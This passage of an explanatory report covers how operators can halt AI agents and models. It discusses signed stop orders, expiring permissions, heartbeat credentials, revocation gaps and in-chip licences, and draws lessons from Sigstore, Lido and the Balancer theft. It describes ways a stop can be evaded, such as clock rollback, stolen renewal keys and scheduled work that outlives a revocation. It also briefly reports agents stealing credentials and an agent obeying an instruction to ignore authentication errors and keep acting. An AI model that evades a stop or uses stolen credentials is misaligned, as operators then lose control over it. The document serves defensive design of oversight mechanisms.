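Statements that expire after five minutes fit within the ten-minute target suggested by the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. However, a network fault of just over four minutes could leave servers with an expired statement, so the operator has to decide in advance how its servers should respond. If they only raise an alarm, the attacker gains as much time as people take to act on it. If they halt the model, a halt can be caused by a crash of the signing program or by anyone who can block the network for five minutes.

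The status key should be separate from the stop key because a program uses the status key constantly, which makes it easier to steal. A thief with the status key and control of the network could keep signing "no stop in force" until the delegation ended, but shouldn't be able to halt or restart anything. To prevent false halts, a server should treat "stop in force" only as notice that a stop order exists, and halt only after checking the order itself. Once halted, it should ignore any later "no stop in force" and wait for a resume order. Otherwise, a thief could restart the model with the system's most exposed key.

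### Clocks

An expiry date protects a server only if its clock is correct. An attacker who sets the server's clock back to Monday evening makes Monday's statement look fresh again, and can hide the stop indefinitely by repeating this. Samuel and colleagues warn that an insecure connection to a time server may be enough for an attacker to change the clock. If the clock is instead five minutes ahead, every five-minute statement looks expired on arrival. With seven-day statements, nobody would notice the same error.

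One open question for The Update Framework is whether to add a setting for computers whose clocks are intentionally wrong, since many users seem to have incorrect clocks.

One partial remedy is a timer that counts the seconds since the server last accepted a new statement and ignores changes to the clock. The timer has to survive restarts, or an attacker who can restart the server can reset it. A stronger remedy is for the server to send a random number with each request and for the signing program to include that number in its signed reply. A recorded reply contains the wrong number, so replaying it fails whatever the clock shows. Samuel and colleagues describe Google's Client Update Protocol, which also prevents the replay of server responses without requiring an encrypted connection.

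With random numbers, the servers can no longer share one signature. If 1,000 servers each ask once a minute, the signing program has to produce 1.44 million signatures a day, or about 17 a second. A computer can easily do that, but the signing system has to answer requests from the network, which gives an intruder another way in.

Expiry also depends on the software checking the date. OSV's *CVE-2026-54787* (2026), an entry in a database of software flaws, concerns sigstore-go, a library that verifies software signatures. Versions before 1.2.1 did not compare a signature's timestamp with the validity period of certain long-lived keys. The entry rates the flaw low in severity. A similar omission in a stop-order verifier could let a stolen key keep working after its delegation had ended.

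### Sigstore's five key holders

Sigstore, a free service for signing open-source software, uses TUF to distribute the public keys that its users' programs trust. CNCF's *Announcing the Sigstore Root Key ceremony* (2021) set out a plan for five people to create keys on hardware tokens during a live online broadcast, publish the public halves and together sign the first root file. Sigstore's *A New Kind of Trust Root* named the holders, who came from Red Hat, Google, New York University and Purdue University. Under its plan, the holders would meet every four months and serve for about a year and a half on average.

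Sigstore's instructions for the ceremony give a default quorum of three of five for both the root and targets roles. The same people hold the keys for both roles, so separating the two adds little protection against someone who steals three tokens. The snapshot and timestamp keys are online in Google's cloud, along with the keys for any delegated roles. An intruder who controlled all these online keys could hide updates for a time and publish false files in the delegated parts of the repository, but could not change the root.

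The holders can sign without meeting. According to a Sigstore manual, they can expect two or three scheduled signings a year, plus unscheduled ones. Each holder reviews the proposed change on their own computer, signs it with the token and uploads the signature. Anyone going on a long trip should take the token or warn the others. A quorum could probably sign within hours this way, without a ceremony at a guarded site like IANA's. That would still be too slow for a stop order, but fast enough for many resume orders and for revoking a stolen online key. But a token carried in a suitcase is much less protected than an HSM in a safe.

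Renewals start well before files expire. In an example from the manual for TUF-on-CI, the signing software that Sigstore's key holders use, the root file lasts 91 days and signing of the next one starts 35 days before the current one expires. Sigstore's own root file presumably lasts longer, because Sigstore schedules only two or three signings a year. Sigstore also automatically checks whether its files will still be valid two days later, which gives staff a short time to repair a failed renewal.

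There appears to be no recorded theft of a Sigstore root key. The closest thing to an emergency was a flaw, reported in 2024, that let an attacker copy signing keys from some of the YubiKey tokens the root key holders use. The attacker would need the token, its PIN and specialised equipment, so jku recommended replacing the keys in *yubikey updates* but saw no need to rush.

Replacing all five keys at once was awkward because the new root file would need signatures from the same person's old and new keys, and the signing software probably didn't fully support this yet. The alternative was to replace fewer than three keys at a time, which would take at least three rounds, or about a year at Sigstore's scheduled pace. Samuel and colleagues had advised projects to use different types of key and different software to generate them, so that one flaw doesn't affect every key. The same advice applies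 to tokens.

A routine root update at Sigstore caused more visible trouble. Sigstore warned users that its next root file would follow a newer version of the TUF specification, and that releases of its signing program Cosign before 2.2.0 could not load it. After the change, automated software builds began failing with the message "invalid key". In SLSA's *"Generate builder" and "Run sigstore/cosign-installer" steps failing*, a bug report for a set of build tools, one user complained that the error was holding up a release candidate. Installing a newer Cosign fixed the problem. If an AI operator made a similar change, servers with old verifiers could reject the new delegation and every stop order signed under it. The operator should test a new root file on every version of the verifier still in use before relying on it.

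Clients can also fall behind without any attacker. According to a bug report from Sigstore, one of its client libraries looked for new files only after its stored timestamp file had expired. If Sigstore withdrew a key before then, the client would keep trusting it until the file expired. The developers agreed to change this, although the client would then have to contact the server more often. Sigstore's *package tuf*, the documentation for a client library, still lists an option to rely on stored files until they expire. For a stop-order server, such an option would make the longest delay an attacker could cause the normal delay.

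### PyPI's online keys

The TUF design for PyPI, the public repository for Python software, also has to allow fast publication. In an early prototype, Samuel and colleagues gave each of PyPI's more than 8,000 libraries a separate role. The snapshot file was about 1.5 MB, or 460 KB compressed, which was close to what the existing unprotected tool downloaded on each run.

*PEP 458* (Kuppusamy, Diaz and colleagues, 2013) proposed a version for PyPI, and Python's developers had approved it by mid-2020. Adoption has been slow. *Implement PEP-458* (jku, 2020), a request for support in pip, the program that installs Python packages, was still open and marked as blocked in May 2025.

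Python developers expect a new release to be available as soon as they upload it, and a quorum of people with offline keys could not sign every upload. PEP 458 therefore uses online keys to sign uploads, which its companion proposal, PEP 480, calls the "minimum security model". An intruder who controlled those keys could sign malicious packages until the root key holders replaced the keys. Computers that had already installed a malicious package would need a separate clean-up.

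## Emergency pause committees on blockchains

Some financial services that run on blockchains already use signed stop orders, and may have only minutes to send one before a thief takes all their funds. Many have a division of authority similar to that between an offline root key and an online key. Holders of the service's tokens can vote on important changes, which takes days, and they appoint a small committee that can halt parts of the service immediately.

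A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly. A smart contract is a program stored in that record, and it can hold money and pay it out according to its code. Nobody can simply switch it off, because all those computers run it. To allow someone to halt the contract, its programmers generally have to write a pause function before they publish it. Once an authorised account calls that function, the contract rejects some or all requests until the pause ends.

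Each account has a private key, and the key's holder signs every call to a contract, so a call to the pause function is a signed stop order. The blockchain's computers check the signature, and the contract checks that the account is allowed to pause it. Delivery is much easier than for the operator with 1,000 servers, because every computer on the blockchain applies the pause once the transaction is recorded. The committee usually shares a multisig, an account that acts only when a set number of members approve.

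The security company OpenZeppelin (2019) explained the reason for such a split when it reviewed a change to Compound, a lending service. Compound planned to delay every action by its administrators by at least two days, so that users could leave if the administrators turned malicious. But the delay would also have kept honest administrators from reacting to a serious bug, so the change added a "pause guardian" who could act without delay. According to Gauntlet's *Guide to Protocol Risk Controls*, such guardians can disable minting (which is how users make deposits), borrowing, transfers and liquidations. The list doesn't include withdrawals, so a rogue guardian can't use this power to lock up users' deposits.

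### Lido's GateSeal

Lido pools its users' ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and locks it up to help run the network in return for a reward. If someone finds a flaw in the contracts that handle withdrawals, Lido may need to stop them at once, but a vote of its token holders takes days. Lido's documentation page *GateSeal* describes a contract that lets a committee pause other contracts without waiting for a vote. Whoever creates a GateSeal sets the committee, the contracts it may pause, the length of the pause and an expiry date, and nobody can change these later.

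The committee has six members, and Lido's *Emergency Brakes* gives its quorum as three. A thief therefore needs three keys to forge a pause, and the committee cannot pause anything if four members are absent. The main GateSeals cover withdrawals, and Lido has added others for newer parts of the service.

Contracts under a GateSeal store the time at which a pause ends and then resume automatically, whereas most pause functions store only a yes or no. Lido bases the length of the pause on how long its voters need. It was originally six days, enough for two three-day votes. When Lido lengthened its votes to five days, its *GateSeal Renewal for 2025-2026* proposed a pause of 11 days, which is twice the voting time plus one day. The code allows at most 14 days.

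Each GateSeal works only once. If the committee could pause withdrawals repeatedly, someone with three stolen keys could start a new pause whenever the last one ended and keep users' money locked indefinitely. With a single use, they can stop withdrawals for at most 14 days, and the token holders can vote to end the pause sooner. But a false alarm also uses up the GateSeal. Lido then has no fast pause for those contracts until its voters approve a replacement, although the pause itself gives them time to do so.

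A GateSeal expires after at most a year, even if nobody uses it. To replace it, Lido's contributors deploy and check a new one, and token holders vote twice, first in an informal poll and then on the blockchain. The second vote transfers the right to pause from the old GateSeal to the new one. Lido made this process tedious on purpose and calls the expiry date an "inconvenience bomb", meant to push token holders towards a permanent solution that relies less on a committee.

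### A committee that renews itself

In April 2026 Lido proposed a replacement for its GateSeals. Lido's *CircuitBreaker* says that no committee had triggered a GateSeal in three years, while each new part of the service had added to the work of renewing them. The new contract has no expiry date. Instead, each committee has to send a "heartbeat", a signed message proving that enough members still have working keys, at least once a year. A committee that misses its deadline loses the power to pause and can't restore it, so the token holders have to reappoint or replace the committee. Lido has since deployed the contract and planned to switch to it in June 2026.

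| | First GateSeal | GateSeal, 2025 renewal | CircuitBreaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pause lasts | 6 days | 11 days | 21 days |
| The committee can use it | Once | Once | Once for each contract |
| Authority ends | 1 May 2024 | 1 March 2026 | A year after the last heartbeat |
| Who renews it | Token holders | Token holders | The committee |

The longer pause again follows from the voting rules. Two votes take ten days, and Dual Governance, which delays decisions so that users who object can leave, adds at least four. Lido allows seven more for analysis and preparation. A GateSeal's 14-day maximum would have left no time for that analysis and preparation.

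Heartbeats protect against lost keys better than against stolen ones. An unnoticed theft of GateSeal keys stopped mattering within a year, because the token holders had to authorise the next GateSeal. Someone who steals three CircuitBreaker keys can send heartbeats and so extend the committee's authority until the token holders remove it. In the exposure window formula, V no longer sets a limit. This is tolerable because heartbeats are public, so members could notice one that they didn't send, and because the thief still gets only one pause per contract. An AI operator who let an online stop key extend its own delegation would need similar limits on what the key could do.

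A heartbeat also doesn't show that a pause would work. According to the technical pages of Lido's *CircuitBreaker*, the contract doesn't check in advance that it has permission to pause the contracts on its list, and a later upgrade could remove that permission. A committee could therefore send its heartbeats on time for years and discover in an emergency that the pause fails. It would at least learn of the failure immediately, because CircuitBreaker checks after each pause whether the target has stopped. If the target is still running, the blockchain undoes the whole transaction, and the committee keeps its single use of the pause.

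### Stopping is easier than resuming

Many services give the powers to pause and resume to different people. Euler's *Pause and Upgrade* explains that on this lending service, a pause guardian can put the contract that creates new lending vaults into read-only mode. If the alarm was false, someone with a separate "unpause admin" role restores it. According to Granite's *Guardians*, individual guardians can pause the service, but restarting it requires a governance decision. Gearbox also treats the power to unpause as more sensitive than the power to pause, according to its *Pausable/Unpausable admin*.

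As with trains, a wrongful restart can do more harm than a wrongful halt. Separating the power to halt from the power to restart also lets a service require fewer approvals for a halt. On Lido, any guardian on a separate committee can halt deposits after detecting a malicious one, so one honest guardian is enough even if all the others collude.

Lido's withdrawals are an exception because a long pause is itself a danger to users. They resume without anyone's approval when a temporary pause ends. The same six committee members can make the pause indefinite when Dual Governance is holding up a decision, but this takes five signatures instead of the three needed for a temporary pause, so two unwilling members can block it.

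An AI operator could adopt the higher quorum for long stops, but automatic resumption would be risky for a model halted because it was dangerous. Anyone who could delay the operator's decision long enough, including the model's own agents, could restart the model without forging a signature.

### The Balancer theft

The exchange Balancer keeps users' deposits in pools, which traders use to swap one token for another. On 3 November 2025 an attacker exploited a rounding error in some of its version 2 pools. The code always rounded certain amounts down, which normally cost a pool almost nothing. The attacker made dozens of tiny swaps in one transaction, so that the errors accumulated until the pool's shares were priced far too low, and then profited from the false price.

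The timeline combines Rekt's *Balancer*, Crypto Radar News (2025), and *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* by Certora, a security company that worked with Balancer. Only Crypto Radar News, a small blog, gives the exact times of the pause, but they match the intervals Rekt gives.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 07:45 | Attacks on the pools begin |
| 07:46 | Monitoring software from the company Hypernative detects abnormal swaps |
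| 08:06 | Hypernative's emergency controls trigger |
| 08:07 | The controls finish pausing the "v6" pools |
| 08:15 | Certora notices the attack |
| 08:39 | The first copycat attack takes place |
| About 09:45 | Berachain, a blockchain with a copy of Balancer's code, halts completely |
| 10:30 | Certora identifies the rounding error |

The pause came 22 minutes after the attack began and more than two hours before Certora found the cause. Whoever can order a stop therefore shouldn't have to wait for a diagnosis. But even this largely automated response took twice as long as the ten-minute target suggested by the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Nearly all the delay came between the first alert and the trigger, perhaps because people checked the alert or the software waited for stronger evidence.

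Balancer could not pause its older "v5" pools because their code allowed a pause only for a limited period after launch, which had expired. The pools still held users' money. ForkLog, relaying Balancer's account, reports that v5 pools were hit hardest and that the automatic pause saved v6 pools from extensive losses.

Estimates of the damage differ, partly because some include services that had copied Balancer's code. Balancer's post-mortem, as reported in AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack*, put the theft at $121.1 million and the amount protected or recovered at $45.7 million. CertiK's *Balancer Incident Analysis* estimates losses of about $113 million at Balancer itself and about $16 million at two copies. These totals do not separate the v5 pools from the v6 pools, so they can't show how much the pause saved.

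A working pause on the v5 pools would probably have come too late for much of the money. Rekt reports that the security company PeckShield had counted $70.8 million drained by about 08:20, 13 minutes after the v6 pause. What happened afterwards is a stronger reason for keeping the pause. BlockSec's *In-Depth Analysis* (2025) concludes that being unable to halt the service worsened the damage and enabled many of the later and copycat attacks. The attacker had left a working helper program on the blockchain that anyone could reuse, and copycats were still active a week later.

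Xeonus and 0xDanko, in *[BIP-892] Distribution of Rescued Funds from Balancer v2 November 3rd 2025 Attacks*, describe how Balancer and Certora moved about $4.1 million out of at-risk pools before anyone attacked them. To divide this money, they used ownership records taken about 67,000 Ethereum blocks after the first theft. At 12 seconds a block, that is more than nine days, which suggests that the pools stayed exposed for that long. If Balancer had been able to pause these pools, it could have protected them on the first morning.

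#### Expiry without renewal

Both Balancer and Lido let the power to pause expire, but only Lido had a way to renew it. Lido's expiry date applied to one committee's authority, and voters could appoint another committee for the same contracts. After Balancer's expiry date, nobody could pause the pool. If an AI operator's server followed Balancer's design, it would stop accepting stop orders once its first delegation ended, even from a new key that the root had properly certified.

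A short delegation is therefore safe only if a replacement can always follow it, for as long as the model runs. Balancer's pools could also have handled the end of the pause period differently. If the code had switched each pool to withdrawals only at that point, users could have taken their money out, and the attacker would have had no swaps to exploit. (According to an article on MEXC, Balancer's new pools have extended pause capabilities and round-the-clock monitoring.)

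The missing pause also led others to use much broader powers. Berachain's validators, the operators who run the blockchain, halted the whole chain, then changed its rules to reverse the damage. A white-hat hacker had taken $12.86 million there during the attack to protect it, and the users eventually got it back. Polygon's validators refused to process the attacker's transactions, and Sonic froze the attacker's accounts and set their balances to zero. These measures protected money, but the Berachain halt also blocked people who had never used the exchange. When a narrow stop is unavailable, people under pressure will probably use a wider one, as Anthropic did when it couldn't separate its foreign users from the rest.

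### When someone captures the vote

These designs rely on token holders to correct a misbehaving committee, so they assume that the vote is harder to capture than the committee's keys. On the blockchain Neutron, capturing the vote was cheap. The writer Molly White reports in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* that someone spent $20,200 on enough tokens to pass a vote giving them control of two applications that held $9.5 million. Neutron had already gone into maintenance mode, which may explain why its tokens cost so little.

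The thief had captured the equivalent of the root key, and no committee below it could have revoked that authority. Operators paused Neutron, and validators then stopped the connected Cosmos Hub blockchain for about 24 hours, but the thief had already moved $1.8 million out of reach. During the halt, the validators moved about 1.73 million ATOM, Cosmos Hub's currency, from the thief's wallet to an account controlled by a group of validator companies. This was much better than losing the full $9.5 million, but a group that could stop a whole network had also used the stop to move someone's assets. Most people would support doing that to a thief, but the same power could be used against other account holders.

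An AI operator's offline root key can't be acquired by buying votes. But a government or company that let shareholders, members or outside parties vote on delegations would have to consider how much it would cost someone to buy a majority.

### The objection that a pause key centralises power

A pause key gives a small committee some control over a blockchain service, although such services advertise that no small group controls them. *Lido Circuit Breaker*, by the research firm Four Pillars, presents the choice as one between votes that take days and the risk of trusting a few people. On Lido's forum, Four Pillars asked how long a decentralised service could justify such an arrangement. A defender of the proposal answered, "as long as the protocol can fail faster than governance can respond."

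He also considered two ways to do without the committee. One is formal verification, which means mathematically proving that the code meets its specification. He expected this to take years for a service of Lido's size, and the specification could still be wrong. Balancer's history supports him. Certora had proved in 2022 that certain pools would stay solvent, but as Rekt explains, the proofs did not cover rounding in nearly empty pools.

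Another approach is to let anyone pause a contract by proving that it has broken a fixed rule. For example, a trader who swaps one token for another and back again should never end up with more than they started with. Certora says that checking this rule would have revealed Balancer's flaw. This kind of pause needs no trusted committee, but someone has to think of the right rule beforehand, and a service can fail without breaking any rule. Similarly, a server could automatically halt an AI agent when it reads a store of passwords, but a person would still need a stop key for dangers nobody had listed.

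Defenders mainly reply that the committee can do very little. It can't take money or change the code, and it can pause only the listed contracts, once and for a fixed time. Lido's *Renew GateSeal for the Withdrawal Queue and Validator Exit Bus Oracle* argues that even a false alarm only delays withdrawals for a limited period. This answers the fear of a rogue committee well, because the contract enforces the limits whatever the members intend. Still, two or three weeks without access to savings could hurt some users badly, and the limits don't protect against a committee that fails to act.

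Code also can't determine when a committee should act, and some committees have gone a long time without deciding this. Compound's community multisig can pause parts of the service and cancel malicious proposals, though voters must periodically renew its power to cancel. A proposal on the voting site Tally acknowledged that the committee's operating procedures had been undefined for years. The committee's members had only recently revealed their identities to one another and begun to agree on ground rules.

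## Permission to run that lapses: AI agents and AI chips

A stop order fails if an attacker blocks it or if nobody knows where to send it. A permission that lapses avoids both problems, because the AI system may run only while it holds a fresh signed permission. The operator stops the system by not renewing the permission, so no message has to get through. Short-lived web certificates work the same way, but an AI agent can do a great deal of damage in the six days that such a certificate lasts. Researchers therefore propose permissions that last seconds or minutes for agents. Proposals for AI chips, which are harder to reach, use permissions that last days.

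### Stopping time and the cost of renewals

The longest a stop can take is the remaining life of the permission plus the time to enforce its end:

T(stop) = L(remaining) + T(enforce)

In the worst case, the operator decides to stop just after a renewal, and L is the permission's full length. Enforcement takes almost no time if a server checks the permission before every action. If the server checks only when a job starts, the job can keep running for hours after the permission expires.

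The table shows what three lengths would mean for an operator with 10,000 agents.

| Permission lasts | Renewals a day, each at the last moment | Renewals a day, each at the halfway point | Time to repair a fault if agents renew halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 14.4 million | 28.8 million | 30 seconds |
| 1 hour | 240,000 | 480,000 | 30 minutes |
| 30 days | 333 | 667 | 15 days |

Only the 60-second permission meets the ten-minute target suggested by the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The agents could have posted working credentials on their message board before a one-hour permission ran out. A 30-day permission might not have halted the checkpoint that OpenAI overlooked before staff found it, ten days after they began stopping runs.

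Parakhin (2026) estimates in *The Bureaucracy of Speed* that even a 60-second delay in revoking access allows about 6,000 unauthorised calls at 100 operations per tick, and about 600,000 at the scale of a large cloud service.

One computer can sign even 28.8 million renewals a day, or 333 a second. But no person can approve renewals at that rate, so the key that signs them has to be online and work automatically at all hours. If permissions lasted 30 days, a quorum of people could approve them for all 10,000 agents at a monthly meeting, using keys that otherwise stay in a safe. A system with a shorter permission stops sooner when renewals end, but the key that signs those renewals is more exposed.

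### Heartbeats for groups of agents

AI agents often start other agents to share their work. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent with 50 sub-agents, each able to change a company's software. The operator sees that the first agent is writing insecure code and shuts it down, but the sub-agents keep working because each has an access token that lasts an hour. Deochake, who works at the security company SentinelOne, calls such sub-agents zombie agents.

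Under the proposed scheme, a sub-agent can act only if it has a recent heartbeat from the agent that started it, its parent. A heartbeat is a short message that the parent signs every ten seconds. (Lido's pause committees use the same word for a message they send at least once a year.) The scheme works as follows:

1. The parent signs the number of the current ten-second interval and sends this heartbeat to its sub-agents.
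2. A sub-agent asks a server to do something, such as change a file. The server replies with a random number.
3. The sub-agent signs the random number together with its latest heartbeat, using its own key.
4. The server checks both signatures, checks that this sub-agent belongs to this parent, and refuses the request if the heartbeat is more than three intervals old.

The server is the verifier here. It needs a clock and the parent's public key, stored in advance, but doesn't have to contact anyone. Once the operator shuts down the parent, the heartbeats end and every sub-agent loses access.

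Deochake proves an upper limit on how long this takes:

W ≤ W(max) + Δh + ε

W(max) is the greatest age at which servers accept a heartbeat (30 seconds), Δh is the time between heartbeats (10 seconds), and ε is the error between the two clocks. The extra ten seconds arise because servers count whole intervals. Servers accept a heartbeat signed at the start of interval 100 until the end of interval 103, 40 seconds later. In a test with these settings, access ended after 39.2 seconds. One stress test with shorter intervals and three levels of agents took 8.16 seconds, slightly over the limit of 8 seconds. Deochake counts this as a pass, and the excess may come from how the test measured time.

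#### What the comparison with ordinary tokens shows

The paper's headline figure, a 90-fold improvement over ordinary access tokens, comes from comparing 40 seconds with a token lifetime of one hour. The improvement over a five-minute certificate is 7.5-fold. An operator could also issue ordinary tokens that last 40 seconds, but would then have to renew each one separately.

The greater advantage is that one heartbeat serves any number of sub-agents. For 10,000 sub-agents, the parent signs 8,640 heartbeats a day instead of millions of permissions. Each heartbeat must still reach every sub-agent, but it is only 168 bytes long, so the traffic is about 168 kilobytes a second. In tests with 10 to 10,000 sub-agents, a server always took about 0.2 milliseconds to check each request.

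Deochake also tried the scheme on live agents that used the language model GPT-4o-mini to review code, query databases and run commands. Five were working when the test killed their parent. With one-hour tokens, they made 175 more calls in 45 seconds and could have continued for the rest of the hour. With heartbeats, they made 48 more calls in 12 seconds and none after that. The abstract's claim of "zero post-revocation tool calls" therefore applies only once the last heartbeat has expired, and the calls made before then could include a seriously harmful one.

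In another test, an agent received an instruction to ignore authentication errors and keep going. It obeyed, but servers refused all ten of its attempts. Under this scheme, the stop doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. When a filter on the agent's inputs and outputs was the only defence, the same instruction led to 20 successful calls.

Deochake got these results from working software, but ran it on one workstation with simulated network faults. Nobody has reported using it across a large company's real systems. The time limit starts only when the operator shuts down the parent, so it doesn't include the time needed to notice the problem. The scheme also assumes that the operator can shut the parent down.

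Heartbeats would also have done little to stop OpenAI's agents from using the passwords and keys they took from Hugging Face, because a server that accepts an ordinary password doesn't check for a heartbeat. To stop agents that have stolen credentials, the operator needs to apply the permission to the model itself, so that the program running the model stops producing output when the permission ends.

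### When someone steals a renewal key

Someone who steals a renewal key can keep a system running after its operator has tried to stop it. Short-lived permissions don't limit how long this can continue, because the thief can sign new ones.

In the heartbeat scheme, the damage from a stolen key depends on whose key it is. A sub-agent's key is of little use without fresh heartbeats. When Deochake simulated the theft of a sub-agent's key and then shut down the parent, the thief lost access after 13 seconds. But a thief with the parent's heartbeat key can produce heartbeats indefinitely. The operator then has to instruct every server to stop accepting that key, and a server cut off from the network won't receive the instruction.

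Deochake proposes keeping the heartbeat key in a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that doesn't reveal its keys, and claims that misusing the key would then require a physical attack or a side-channel attack, which deduces secrets from details such as power use. This seems too optimistic, because an intruder who controls the parent's software could probably get heartbeats from the enclave, much as DigiNotar's intruder got signatures from its hardware security module. An end date on the heartbeat key, set by an offline root key, would limit how long an intruder could misuse it, even at servers that no message can reach.

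If agents can change or copy themselves, someone could restore an old version together with its old authority. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) proposes protection against this kind of replay. In its scheme, heartbeats are one way to cut off a whole line of agents, provided that the scheme's assumptions about timing and keys hold.

In the Agent Control Protocol, a draft standard for agents that act on other organisations' systems, each institution has a signing key in a hardware security module, and a registry lists the institution's public key for others to check. Fernandez (2026), in *Agent Control Protocol*, acknowledges that if the signing key is stolen, then until a server receives notice of the revocation, the thief can issue permissions that the server can't distinguish from real ones. After that, the server rejects everything signed with the key, including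 permissions that the institution issued before the theft, but it can't undo completed actions.

That delay is D + R + S in the exposure window formula, and the protocol sets no limit on it. Fernandez leaves faster detection to whoever deploys the system, and notes that nobody can revoke a key while the registry is unavailable. The protocol also calls each institution's key a root key, but that key has to be online because it signs everyday permissions and replies to requests. The nearest equivalent to an offline root key is the key of the authority that runs the registry.

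The protocol's execution tokens do shorten the time a stop takes. The agent receives one before each approved action, and each token is valid for a short time and can be used once, for that action on that resource. If the operator stops issuing tokens, the agent has at most the few it hasn't used yet. Issuing tokens this way requires a new decision and signature for every action.

### Work that continues after a stop

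An agent can leave behind work that no longer depends on the agent or its permission. Suppose it reserves 50 cloud servers and queues an instruction for another program to start them at midnight. At 23:00 the operator cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and confirms that its process has ended. At midnight the other program reads the instruction and starts the servers.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains why none of the operator's three steps prevents this. In common agent protocols, cancelling a task is a request, and a reply confirms only that the other side received it or tried to comply. Revoking a token stops that token, but the agent may have already used it to create another, or the queue may not check it again. The end of a process shows only that one program on one computer has stopped. An expiry date has the same weakness if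 nothing checks it at midnight, and T(enforce) in the formula for stopping time then has no limit.

#### Cuts and fences

Their solution has two parts. The operator first makes a cut, a permanent record that retires the current version of the root. They use "root" to mean an original grant of authority, such as one customer's permission, not a cryptographic key. If the agent was working under version 7, nobody can issue new permissions under version 7 after the cut. The queued message already has its permission, so the cut doesn't affect it.

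Each service that can make an action take effect then installs a fence, a rule that rejects anything authorised under version 7. In the example, the cloud provider checks the version at midnight, just before it would start the servers, and refuses. Services will install their fences at slightly different times, so some version 7 actions may still get through after the cut. Each service has to issue a signed receipt for every one it lets through.

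The operator also needs to know when the stop is complete. Two services can each correctly report that they have no work left while a message is still travelling between them. Zhu and Wang therefore give every transfer its own number and require a record of its arrival, rejection or expiry. A checking program collects these records, never counting a timeout as success, and returns one of three results: the old authority can cause no more actions, it can still cause actions, or the evidence isn't sufficient to decide.

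Any of the work that also has a second customer's permission can continue, but only after the system explicitly moves it to that permission and checks that the permission is still valid. Otherwise, a stop for one customer would either halt another customer's work or leave a way around the stop.

#### The 17 test cases

Zhu and Wang built a test version and ran 17 cases. Seven show directly what happens to an action an agent scheduled before the stop.

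| Operator's response | Cases | Scheduled action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancels the task and receives confirmation | 2 | Takes effect |
| Makes a cut without a fence | 1 | Takes effect |
| Makes a cut and installs a fence | 2 | Rejected |
| Does both, after which the system restarts or an outdated process tries the action | 2 | Rejected |

The other ten cases tested the record-keeping. In two of them, a service could not supply enough evidence, so the checker did not confirm the stop. All 17 cases gave the expected result. A separately written checker produced the same results and rejected all 44 records that had been altered to look consistent.

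The experiment supports the claim that the fence stops scheduled work, because the worker and the action were the same with and without it. But everything ran locally, without a cloud company, payment service or other outside provider, and the "actions" were harmless entries in a file. The experiment didn't measure token revocation or process exit, so the argument about them rests on reasoning. In practice, the hardest task may be persuading providers to install fences. If a service doesn't list its pending work or enforce a fence, the operator can't prove that the stop is complete.

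### Revocations that arrive without taking effect

Even where the verifiers would enforce a revocation, the operator may wrongly believe that they have received it. Large systems often send revocations to a few receivers, which pass them on to the gateways that allow or refuse each action. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide the process into six stages:

| Stage | What has happened |
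|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | The message is waiting to go out |
| C2 | A receiver has acknowledged it |
| C3 | The receiver has checked and stored it |
| C4 | Every gateway concerned is refusing the old permission |
| C5 | No forbidden action has taken effect during a set period |

Liu and colleagues tested the gap between C3 and C4 on 16 cloud machines. Two receivers each served four gateways, and a network rule cut one receiver off from its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored every revocation, so the sender detected no problem. Yet 112 of 225 calls made with the revoked permission took effect. The result was the same in all 30 rounds, and again when they repeated the experiment on a new set of machines.

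The 50% share doesn't generalize beyond this test, because the test assigned 112 calls to the four isolated gateways. The experiment does show that a stored revocation may have no effect. A program that has records from only the first three or four stages can't distinguish this failure from a successful stop, because the records are identical up to that point.

Liu and colleagues also let an AI agent choose its own actions in ten tasks, each run twice. When the gateways enforced the revocation, they refused all 31 of the agent's later calls. When the revocation was stuck at the receiver, the gateways allowed 344 calls, which caused 145 changes to files or databases. The agent probably made fewer calls in the first case because the refusals led it to give up.

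An operator should therefore wait for confirmation from every gateway before treating a revocation as complete. A missing confirmation only reveals the failure, and no message can reach a gateway that stays cut off. The old permission can still expire there if it was issued with a short lifetime.

### Licences checked inside the chip

Companies train and run large AI models on specialised chips called accelerators. Someone who steals these chips or smuggles them abroad can install them in a building with no outside connection. An operator can't send a stop order there, and whoever controls the software can remove any check it contains.

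Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes putting the check into the chip's circuits. Each chip would contain thousands of small security blocks, and each block would control some essential function, such as addition or the routing of data. A block works as follows:

1. When the chip is switched on, the block's allowance is zero, and the function it controls doesn't work.
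2. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to an authoriser.
3. The authoriser signs a licence for that number.
4. The block checks the signature and adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up one unit. When none are left, the function stops working until the next licence.

The trust anchor is the authoriser's public key, which the manufacturer builds into the circuit. The 128-bit random numbers are very unlikely to repeat, which prevents the replay of old licences. An attacker with physical access to the chip would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the functions they control. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the transistors on an Nvidia H100.

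Petrie leaves open who the authoriser should be, and suggests a national regulator or several countries acting under a treaty.

The allowance counts operations rather than hours, so the block doesn't need a clock, but the stopping time is less certain. A licence for one day at full speed lasts ten days if the owner runs the chip at a tenth of that speed. Owners can't save up permission by switching a chip off, because that resets its allowance to zero.

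#### Designs and existing controls

Nobody has reported building a chip with Petrie's off-switch design. New hardware takes years to develop, and older chips would stay in use for years after that. Data-centre owners may also object to sending out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers for each renewal, since a chip could be made to hide secret data among them.

Some related proposals might be quicker to introduce. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the British research funding agency ARIA, outlines a broader security system for AI chips. A companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), covers a "guarantee processor" and a secure enclosure. Its options include adding hardware to existing products and changing firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip.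 Petrie considers a firmware off-switch the fastest to deploy, but warns that a physical attacker might defeat it by attacking a single point.

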